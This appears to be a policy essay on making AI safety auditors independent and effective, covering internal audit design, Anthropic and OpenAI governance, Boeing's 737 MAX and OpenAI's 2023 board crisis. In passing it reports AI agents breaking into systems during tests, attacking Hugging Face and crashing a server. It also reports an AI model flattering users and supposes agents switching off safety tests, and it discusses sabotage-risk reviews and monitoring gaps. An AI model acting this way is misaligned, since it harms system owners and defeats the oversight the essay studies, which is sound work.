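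Charities face the same problem. METR (2025) sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026, including regular risk assessment across the industry. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the evaluators have too few resources. Developers can provide free computing, as they already do for METR, but an inspector that can't work without it has another reason to stay on good terms with them. A law could solve this by making developers supply a fixed amount of computing for every inspection.

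### Why expertise and independence pull against each other

People learn how the most advanced models behave mainly by working with them, and before release only the developers and those they give access to can do that. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the British institute. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the organisation from which METR grew, and then became head of AI safety at the American institute. Refusing to hire former employees of AI developers would have made both institutes more independent but much less capable.

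Waiting for the ties to fade also makes an inspector's knowledge less current. If a developer releases a major model every 110 days, an employee who leaves and waits two years before inspecting the company will have missed six or seven releases.

Independent inspectors are harder to train than accountants, who can study for an exam, because AI inspection has no agreed body of knowledge. Cotra points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that a good score on an existing test may only show that training taught the model to do well on it. Inspectors therefore have to rely heavily on judgement, which they gain through experience.

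Suppose a former employee of a developer would find 80% of its serious problems but report only 60% of those, because some involve friends. Readers would learn about 48% of the problems. An outsider with no ties who found only 30% of the problems would do worse, even if they reported all of them. The former employee would remain the better choice unless they reported less than 37.5% of the problems they found.

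A mixed team could do better than either. If the expert did the technical work, and a colleague with no ties to the developer received all the findings and controlled the report, readers might learn about most of that 80%. The colleague would need to understand the findings well enough to notice when the expert was downplaying one, but that takes less skill than discovering them. The expert could still leave out a finding, so a second expert should check a sample of the work.

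### Choosing, paying and checking the auditors

Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and research into other ways to pay for audits. Some of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that assess developers or promote such assessments, so they would benefit from a larger market for audits. But most of the proposed rules would also restrict auditors.

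Waiting periods, usually called cooling-off periods, are a familiar remedy. An American accounting firm generally can't audit a company if one of that company's top finance executives worked on the audit within the past year. For AI, it makes sense to be stricter with people leaving an inspectorate than with people joining one. An inspector who joins a developer takes along knowledge of the inspectorate's methods and perhaps of other companies' secrets, while a recruit from a developer brings knowledge the inspectorate badly needs and can start by working on a different company. The inspectorate could pay departing inspectors during the wait so that the rule doesn't put off applicants. Paying 20 of them $200,000 each for a year would cost $4 million.

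Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. The board inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets, and it can fine them or bar them from the work. It found that auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The board deliberately looks for risky audits, so the average audit is probably better. Even so, trained accountants with detailed independence rules often fall short, and their clients would seldom have found out without an overseer.

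An AI version of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) would also have to hire experts, and while there are only a handful of auditors to oversee, those experts might be more useful doing audits. It could start with a small staff that reran samples of tests and investigated complaints, then grow with the industry. It would also need protection from politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, though the Senate removed that provision.

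Public auditors with a legal right of entry would remove three of the ties, because the developer couldn't choose them, pay them or turn them away. Governments would have to offer them much better salaries, as American bank and securities regulators already do by paying more than the ordinary federal scale. But public auditors depend on ministers, who may want a national AI company to succeed or may be negotiating to buy its products. Publishing audit findings, and protecting auditors from dismissal for unwelcome ones, would reduce the risk that ministers influence the findings.

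Pooling fees and assigning auditors is the cheapest remedy and the only one with experimental support, though the evidence comes from a very different industry. It doesn't strictly need a new law. The six companies that signed the accord could pay equal shares into a trust, and trustees with no ties to any of them could assign the auditors and decide when to replace them. A court or a public body should appoint the trustees, because the companies could choose lenient ones and weaken all six audits. The companies are unlikely to set up a trust for the first round, since the accord requires each of them to hire an auditor by the end of December and each will probably choose its own.

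## Setting up an internal safety auditor

An internal safety auditor works for the company it checks, so it starts out less independent than most outside assessors. But it can work there all year and doesn't have to negotiate a contract before seeing the company's files. Banks and other large companies have developed ways to protect internal auditors from the executives they audit, and AI developers could copy most of these protections.

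### Three lines in a bank and in an AI developer

In a bank, traders and loan officers take risks and have to manage them day to day. Risk and compliance officers set limits, such as how much one trading desk may lose in a day, and monitor whether the desk stays within them. Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. The auditors might take 30 past breaches of a limit and find out whether the risk officers noticed each one.

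The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) calls this the Three Lines Model. The older name was "three lines of defence", but according to the Chartered IIA's *Explained* (2020), the profession dropped "defence" because the word suggested that the aim was only to avoid risk.

The profession keeps auditors strictly separate from everyone else. The Chartered IIA's *New lines* states that nobody can be independent of management and also take on management's responsibilities, which include setting and monitoring limits. Auditors can still give advice, but if they take on management's work, someone else has to check it.

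At an AI developer, the teams that train models and build products take the risks. So do many safety researchers, because those who train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or build the filter that blocks them, are making part of the product. Risk officers decide which tests a model must pass before release and monitor it afterwards. Auditors would check whether the tests took place as described, whether anybody left out a bad score, and whether the filter runs everywhere it should.

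A safety researcher who joins the audit team shouldn't audit a test they recently designed, and Gomez and colleagues want a cooling-off period to prevent this.

Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that internal auditors would give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and of how well the company manages them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, if an auditor raised the board's chance of being informed from 10% to 40%, well-informed executives would get their way 54% of the time instead of 81%.

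### Designing the job

Gomez and colleagues focus on what internal auditors examine, who they are, how often they audit and what they can see. They expect the head of audit to have a charter and report directly to the board, but say little about who should appoint or dismiss the head or set the budget. Those decisions matter at least as much, because executives who control them can weaken an auditor who has every other right.

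In the **charter**, the board states what the auditors may examine and demand. A manager who refuses a request is then disobeying the board, rather than having a disagreement with a colleague that a senior executive would usually win. An AI developer's charter should explicitly include unreleased models and internal AI agents, since a manager could otherwise argue that it covers only products.

**Reporting line.** If the auditor reports to the chief executive or the head of safety, that person can soften or delay findings. Reporting directly to the board avoids this. The chief executive should still receive the findings, because management has to fix the problems, but shouldn't be able to edit what the directors read.

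**Appointment, dismissal and pay.** The profession's standards require the board to authorise the appointment and removal of the head of audit. This may not help much if the chief executive sits on the board and chose most of its members, so a committee of independent directors is a better choice for this role. Gomez and colleagues also want to insulate auditors from incentives tied to developing or releasing models. That would be awkward for AI developers, which pay many employees partly in shares. An auditor with $3 million of shares would lose $150,000 if a finding reduced the company's value by 5%. Paying auditors entirely in cash would solve this, but the company would have to offer large salaries to compete for the same people.

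The head of audit normally proposes a plan for the next 12 months, and the board approves it. If the plan contains ten audits and the finance department pays for only four, the executives have cancelled six audits without objecting to any of them. The board should therefore approve the budget together with the plan, and keep some money in reserve for emergencies.

**Access.** Internal auditors usually have the right to see everything, which Gomez and colleagues accept is dangerous for material such as model weights. They suggest protections similar to the reading rooms and restricted teams that outside assessors can use. If the company still withholds technical evidence, they want the auditors to offer only limited assurance and explain what they couldn't check.

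Documents alone can be misleading. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it had failed to fix a known weakness in its software before thieves stole the personal data of about 147 million people from it in 2017.

An internal auditor's scope can cover the model, the systems around it or how the company makes decisions. The table draws on a comparison by Gomez and colleagues.

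| What auditors examine | Example of a question | How quickly the answer goes out of date | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Does the filter block dangerous requests when someone tries to get around it? | Quickly | Whether a thief could steal the weights |
| The systems around it | Would anyone notice if the filter stopped running? | More slowly | How often attacks on the filter succeed |
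| Decisions | Did the people who approved the release see the bad test results? | Slowly | Whether the safeguards work |

Auditing decisions is the cheapest and least disruptive of the three options, so a developer may be tempted to do only that. Combining all three costs the most, but Gomez and colleagues consider it the most resilient option because one part of the audit can catch what another misses.

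**Frequency.** Most industries audit high-risk areas once a year. At the usual pace of major releases, a developer would release about three models between yearly audits. Gomez and colleagues recommend yearly audits at minimum, plus unscheduled reviews of six to eight weeks when something goes wrong. More frequent full audits would take a lot of time from safety staff's own work. Automated checks could constantly monitor records such as access logs, but someone would need to audit those checks too.

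**Staff.** A developer can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm to do the whole audit, or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues prefer an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The head knows the company and can handle its most sensitive files, while the specialists add skills and make the audit more credible to outsiders. But the head could withhold the most damaging files from the specialists and give them a summary instead, so the specialists' contract should let them report missing evidence to the board.

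This advice comes from practice in other industries and the paper's judgement, not from trials at AI developers. It fits the experience of Monzo, a British online bank, which outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later mixed outside staff with its own, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. A developer that needs a team quickly could do the same, as long as the board controls the contract.

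Developers that sign the EU's code of practice have another reason to set up an internal safety auditor. The code requires them to make somebody responsible for assessing whether they manage systemic risks adequately, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. It lets them decide how to organise and staff the work.

### Anthropic's reviews of its own reports

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risks, company experts write a risk report every three to six months and other employees criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about training or release. They have to send their decision, the report and the employees' criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after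 deciding.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as five people with no financial interest in the company who can elect and remove some of its directors. The directors and trustees can read the auditor's criticism itself, which is more useful than management's summary. But by the time they read it, the company may have already acted on the decision being criticized.

As an exception, the board and the trust must both approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create. Requiring both approvals for every report would give internal critics much more influence, because executives would have to answer their objections first.

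The Responsible Scaling Officer is a manager, not an auditor. The officer approves decisions about training and release, interprets the policy and makes sure it has enough resources. An auditor would have to check whether the officer did those things well.

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team comes closer to auditing. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which the team and METR each reviewed the company's assessment of whether its models might sabotage its work. Both could see evidence that was not in the report. Anthropic also gave them all the text it had redacted and asked whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025).

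The reviewers agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but questioned some of its arguments and evidence. The exercise led Anthropic to revise its account of how sabotage might happen, and supported training changes meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. The company published the report and both reviews even though some disagreements remained.

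This is useful peer review, because Anthropic's staff influenced a colleague's work and readers could see where they disagreed. It isn't internal audit, because the team reviewed a document that others had chosen to write. The policy doesn't give the team a charter, a budget or the right to choose what to investigate. Its members also do safety research at Anthropic, so somebody else would need to audit that research.

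Internal peer review can still help an outside assessor, who can see which claims the company's own reviewers doubted and start with those. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that METR received a draft of Anthropic's internal review when it assessed a February 2026 risk report.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included a review by Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the review raised some of the same concerns as human critics and pointed to a redacted item. An AI model can read 186 pages quickly and may spot contradictions that tired human reviewers miss. But the report was partly about whether Claude models can be trusted, so a review by Claude can't count as independent.

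In the policy, the company also promises that outsiders will review about once a year whether it followed its main procedures. This is the closest thing to an audit in the policy, but it is narrow because the reviewers don't judge whether the outcomes were safe. The trust can also request an outside review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz notes that it hadn't done so for the August report.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic announced tighter isolation for risky tests, real-time monitoring and new rules for outside testers. It also described a month in spring when it froze changes to its model-training tasks and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems. These measures improve how managers control risk but don't change who oversees them.

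Anthropic admits in the same announcement that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors, so faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. It is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. An internal auditor could test whether the stricter rules work by asking someone from another team to judge 50 dismissed warnings again.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the new teams

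OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent committee of the board, with authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee oversees management, as a bank's audit committee does, but OpenAI said that company leaders would brief it on safety tests. An internal auditor reporting to the committee would give it a second source of information.

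Below the committee, OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group of senior safety staff. Under the company's April 2025 rules, the group, like a risk officer, reviews evidence about dangerous abilities and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide.

Google DeepMind's published arrangements in 2025 relied on internal councils, including one for responsibility and safety and another for the risks of very advanced AI. Senior executives led both councils, so the councils were part of management. Alphabet, Google's parent company, already has an internal audit department that answers to a board committee. Alphabet could extend that department's charter to cover model safety and hire the technical experts it lacks, which would be easier than starting from nothing.

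| Arrangement | Main job | Type of check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Carries out the safety policy and approves releases | Management |
| Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team | Criticises colleagues' risk reports | Peer review |
| Anthropic's yearly procedural review | Outsiders check whether the company followed its policy | Narrow outside audit |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advises leaders on tests and safeguards | Management |
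| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Oversees safety and can delay a release | Board oversight |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Review risks and plans for dealing with them | Management |

None of these is strictly internal audit, because none combines independence from management, a right to investigate and direct access to the board. The teams promised under the White House accord could be the first real internal auditors, but only if they do more than monitor models, since monitoring is a risk officer's job.

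### What an insider can find early

An internal auditor can learn at a staff meeting that a monitoring system is down, months before an outsider might read about it, and can look for problems that nobody has reported. For 11 months, Anthropic failed to run its biological weapons filters on conversations between its models and contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The conversations bypassed the filters because they carried a label for internal use.

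An auditor could have found this by checking a random sample of conversations. If 1% of all conversations skipped the filters, a sample of 300 would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor wouldn't have needed to suspect the contractors, but the sample would have had to include traffic with the internal label. An outside assessor testing the public chatbot would have found the filters working normally.

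Being inside a company isn't enough, though. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar to Anthropic notes that one of the break-ins by Anthropic's models happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review of test transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic's employees could have read the transcripts at any time, but the company generally reviewed only a sample of them after the tests.

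An internal auditor might have missed the break-in as well. Audit plans rank areas by how risky they seem, and Anthropic had been more worried about its own systems than about tests that outside firms ran. But an internal auditor has the advantage of being able to change the plan as soon as a competitor reports an incident, without renegotiating a contract.

### The same finding on two desks

The executives can also overrule the auditor, cut its budget or dismiss it. Schuett warns that senior managers may capture an internal audit team. This can happen without threats, because auditors eat lunch with the people they audit and may later need a reference from them.

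Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's monitoring misses 15% of the work its AI agents do. Some of the missed work went into a model that the company plans to release in three weeks. Checking all of it would take six weeks and delay the release, at a cost of $200 million. Outside specialists could check a sample in ten days for $600,000.

In one company, the auditor reports to the chief executive, who asks the head of engineering about the gap and is told that it has existed for months without causing trouble. The chief executive accepts the risk, and the finance department postpones the $600,000 until next year. At its next quarterly meeting, after the release, the board reads that monitoring covers 85% of agents' work and is improving. This is true, and the chief executive may have been right about the risk. But nobody examined the records, and the chief executive, who alone could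 have ordered an examination, had a $200 million incentive not to.

In another company, the same report goes to the chief executive and a committee of independent directors on the same day. The committee has its own $3 million budget, so it hires the specialists immediately. It also asks management to reply in writing within five days. The specialists finish more than a week before the planned release. If they find nothing, the release goes ahead on time. If they find that agents switched off two safety tests, the directors have evidence that doesn't come from the people who want to launch.

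The chief executive can still argue that the problem is minor, and the full board may agree. The committee may not have the right to delay the release by itself. But the chief executive has to persuade directors who have seen the evidence, and the minutes will record what they knew. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore serious warnings. The chief executive also can't fire the auditor without the committee's consent.

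This arrangement has drawbacks. A committee that receives all the small complaints will soon stop reading them, so the charter should say which findings are serious enough to send to the committee immediately. Directors may also know less about AI than the executives do, and could delay a safe model because they found a frightening report easier to understand than the reply to it.

How well the committee can protect the auditor also depends on who can replace the committee's members. At Anthropic, the trust can elect and remove some directors, so a committee of those directors would depend less on the chief executive than most board committees do. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who support an auditor against him.

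## Testing whether an internal auditor can stop a release

An auditor with a good charter and a direct line to the board can tell the directors that a model isn't ready. To find out whether the model would then wait, ask these questions in order:

1. Does the auditor see the model before the decision? An auditor who gets the test results after launch can only help with the next model.
2. Does the release need the auditor's consent? Without that requirement, the auditor is an adviser.
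3. Who can override a refusal? Independent directors are much harder to persuade than the executive who wants to launch.
4. Does anybody record the override and report it outside the company? Executives take more care over a written reason that a regulator will read.
5. Has the auditor ever stopped or delayed anything?

If an auditor has never stopped a release, it is hard to tell whether it has the power to do so. Suppose one release in ten has a serious flaw and the auditor catches half of these flaws. Over 20 releases, an auditor with a real veto would have about a 36% chance of never using it. Over 100 releases, that chance would be under 1%.

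Requiring an internal auditor's consent also creates a problem, because internal auditors aren't supposed to make management decisions. An auditor who approved a release would later have to audit that approval. A developer could avoid this by asking the auditor only to confirm that the required tests took place and that the decision-makers saw the results. No release would go ahead without that confirmation unless a committee of independent directors waived it in writing. Gomez and colleagues include release gates and override controls among the things an internal audit could examine.

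### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

Under the policy Anthropic has followed since July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer "make the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about development or deployment. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two. Employees who criticise a draft risk report can only advise them.

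The timing is also weak, because Anthropic doesn't write a full risk report for each release. Instead, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model it uses only internally, it has 30 days to publish this analysis after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks. Such a model could write the company's software for a month before outsiders read about its risks. The next full report must explain how the company made these internal decisions and whether they still look reasonable.

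According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Two weeks would be long enough for an internal auditor to check that the required tests had taken place, if the company gave an auditor that job.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, bars it from deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable and requires it to document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable for any model it deploys.

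Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, calls the second framework a watered-down version of the first. The first covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the second mostly covers models it releases. But OpenAI can be penalized under California's SB 53 for breaking the second framework, so that framework is probably easier to enforce, even though it is weaker.

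OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power than any other body at either company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured conditions when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Under these conditions, the committee, which belongs to the nonprofit that controls the corporation, can require safeguards or halt a release. Directors making safety and security decisions must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. But OpenAI has not published how it decides what counts as a safety and security decision. Executives could argue that giving an internal AI agent more access to company systems is an ordinary engineering choice.

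| Body | Sees the evidence first? | Consent required? | Who can overrule it? | Who hears of an objection? | Known delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal reviewers | Yes, for risk reports | No | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | None public |
| Anthropic's board and trust | Only if the case relies heavily on the risk from competitors | Only in that case | Nobody in management | Management | None public |
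| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Yes | No | Company leaders | Board committee | None public |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Apparently, in a final review | Yes, on safety and security | Nobody in management | Management | Two formal requests |

Both companies also allow themselves to relax their standards in response to competitors. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong safety case, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model.

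### Delays and overrides on the record

The best evidence that anybody inside a developer can delay a release comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Zico Kolter, who chairs the company's committee, testified that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee's requests for more data before its final review had held up a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted.

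This is better evidence than a promise, because Kolter was testifying in court about past events. But Not For Private Gain points out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee used its power. A two-day delay for a missing document would be much weaker evidence than a two-month delay over a dangerous ability. The lack of resistance might also mean that the committee never asked the company to give up much.

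OpenAI's staff missed a chance to stop the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity by AI agents to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its hacking tests three days later, before the attack. It has not disclosed whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about these warnings.

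OpenAI has itself described overriding testers' concerns in an earlier case. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, although some expert testers had felt before the release that its behaviour was slightly off. The testers couldn't block the update, and OpenAI went ahead because other tests and users' ratings looked good. The new version flattered users excessively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and admitted that launching it had been the wrong call.

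A company can also avoid breaking a rule by changing it first. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with unusual access who tries to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic (2026) describes the change as minor and records it in a public log. The old wording may have been unrealistic, but an auditor checking compliance in June would have found nothing wrong. Auditors should therefore also check rule changes made shortly before a release. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy, so directors can ask why one is urgent.

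*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that after the summer's break-ins, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic for several weeks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI had not disclosed who decided to slow its next model. The Financial Times had reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denies this and says research leaders for each type of risk report to its head of safety. Whether or not the team was disbanded, an auditor would now have to collect evidence from several teams.

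OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra as its first model with "Critical" hacking ability, meaning Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards while such a model is still in development, but OpenAI had not yet specified in the framework what those safeguards were. Until OpenAI finishes writing that standard, an auditor can't easily object that a model falls short of it.

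One of OpenAI's new controls works better because it doesn't depend on someone having the courage to stop work. Its monitoring system alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and work pauses automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. A slow or undecided manager therefore causes a pause, whereas in June the tests continued unless somebody stopped them. But staff still decide when an alert is resolved, so an auditor should check a sample of those decisions.

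OpenAI could apply the same idea to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would give an auditor regular chances to object, provided that someone independent can reject a poor document.

### Anthropic's six-week training delay

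On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety-related projects.

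Six weeks is more than a third of the usual gap between major releases, so the delay was a commercial sacrifice. It shows that a leading developer can hold back an expensive training run before anything goes wrong. Executives who claim that competition makes this impossible will now find it harder to persuade their boards. Anthropic's policy also doesn't seem to have required the delay. Anthropic promises to wait only when it has a clear lead, and Amodei describes American developers as rarely more than a few months apart.

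But management made the decision, so the delay doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic could have imposed it over Amodei's opposition. Much better evidence would be a record of security staff refusing to approve the run and successfully blocking it when executives wanted to start anyway. Management can also end the delay. If the security work is unfinished in January, Anthropic will have to choose between its schedule and its new standard, and outsiders will learn more from that choice than from the original announcement.

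The effect on safety is also uncertain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) calls Dario's essay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, partly because smaller-scale research continues.

Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Adler was talking about the summer's pauses, but the criticism also applies to this one. An internal auditor can verify a delay only if the company has written down its conditions for resuming training.

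### Boeing employees with a regulator's powers

A government could strengthen internal auditors by giving them some of its authority. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long done this with aircraft manufacturers. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees could approve parts of the company's designs on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. Boeing still paid these employees and controlled their careers.

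Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA had at first left 28 of the plane's 87 certification plans to Boeing's delegated employees. By November 2016, they were responsible for 79 of 91. Boeing had a clear warning that same month, almost two years before the first crash, when it surveyed these employees. Of those who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it, according to the House transportation committee's September 2020 report.

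The committee also described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Some employees with delegated authority knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA. In October 2019, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries had already reported signs of undue pressure. The House committee added that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical specialists in Boeing's favour.

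The survey doesn't prove that pressure caused the crashes. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and important FAA officials didn't know how much it had changed, so they couldn't have objected to the change even if they had felt no pressure. But the delegated employees were supposed to tell the FAA about such changes, and people who fear for their careers are less likely to do so.

Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the people who exercise its authority at manufacturers and give them advisers from its own staff. The people it approves have a right to talk to the FAA directly, and a company supervisor who harasses or interferes with them can face a civil penalty. The FAA also took back the final inspection of every new 737 MAX, but let Boeing resume some of those inspections in September 2025.

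In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress concluded that Boeing's new structure gave these employees more independence, but that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and the rankings that decide who is laid off in a downturn. So besides protecting the head of audit from dismissal, an AI developer should have its board committee control the pay and promotion of the auditors who do the testing. An anonymous yearly survey about pressure would cost very little, but an outside assessor should see the answers, because Boeing's own managers had the numbers in 2016.

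### How OpenAI's board lost in five days

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal right to do so because the nonprofit controlled the business and investors had no vote.

The directors gave few details, so employees had little reason to take their side. Many also stood to lose money, because a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion would probably collapse without Altman. Investors pressed for his return. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, then offered jobs to Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to accept.

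That offer decided the matter because employees who walked out could continue almost the same research at Microsoft, instead of losing their work and their computing power. The directors would have kept legal control of a company without employees. By 22 November the two sides had agreed on Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated Sam Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, concluded that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But release approvals had contributed to the directors' distrust of Altman. The journalist Keach Hagey reports that Altman told directors a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three features of GPT-4, and that the director Helen Toner found it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the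 safety board's approval.

An auditor who asks for a three-week delay asks for much less than the directors did, and few employees would resign over it. But a chief executive who wanted to launch could still point out that a competitor has made offers to an important research team. The more valuable the employees' shares are, the more employees have a reason to agree with the chief executive.

In July 2024, employees told the Washington Post that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May. The company had sent invitations to the launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's research on controlling AI smarter than people, resigned that May. Leike wrote that safety had taken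 "a backseat to shiny products".

OpenAI has since changed its formal rules several times. In December 2023 it left release decisions to executives but gave the board the right to reverse them, ETV Bharat reported. The chief executive appointed the members of the Safety Advisory Group, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. Altman left the Safety and Security Committee when it became independent in September 2024, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Three months later, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left the nonprofit with only a minority shareholder's powers, according to Not For Private Gain. The attorneys general prevented that, so the committee can still halt a release.

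The board's membership and OpenAI's financial incentives have changed less. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who didn't also sit on the corporation's, and OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second such director. The coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation, so part-time directors may depend on executives for most of what they know about it. OpenAI is also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, which would give many more people a financial interest in its launch dates.

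Employees might now support a delay. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter in the summer asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI development if necessary. A chief executive who overruled an auditor might lose some of those people, which would give the auditor the employee support that OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023.

### What protects an auditor who objects

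An auditor who is overruled inside the company can still go to a regulator. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which should cover most internal safety auditors. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or someone at the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act.

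The second ground is probably more useful to an auditor. Suppose an auditor finds that a team skipped a test that the developer's published framework requires. Without the results, it may be impossible to show that the model is dangerous, but ignoring the framework can itself violate the act, so the auditor can report it. An engineer who noticed the same thing might fall outside SB 53's special protection and have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

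SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal costs if they win.

The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects current staff, former employees and contractors, and they can go to the authorities without first complaining internally. An employer that punishes somebody who made a report has to prove that it acted for another reason. The AI Office has had a confidential reporting channel since November 2025. But the directive works through the national laws of member states, so an auditor employed in San Francisco may be able to use the channel yet have little protection from being fired.

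An internal auditor's report to the European Commission could do more to stop a release than one to California authorities. The Commission can demand evidence and, in some cases, restrict a model, whereas California's attorney general would have to go to court. Both would struggle to act within days. Regular contact would help, because an official who already knows the auditor and the model needs less explanation in an emergency. Bank supervisors meet regularly with internal auditors for this reason, and AI regulators could do the same without waiting for a complaint.

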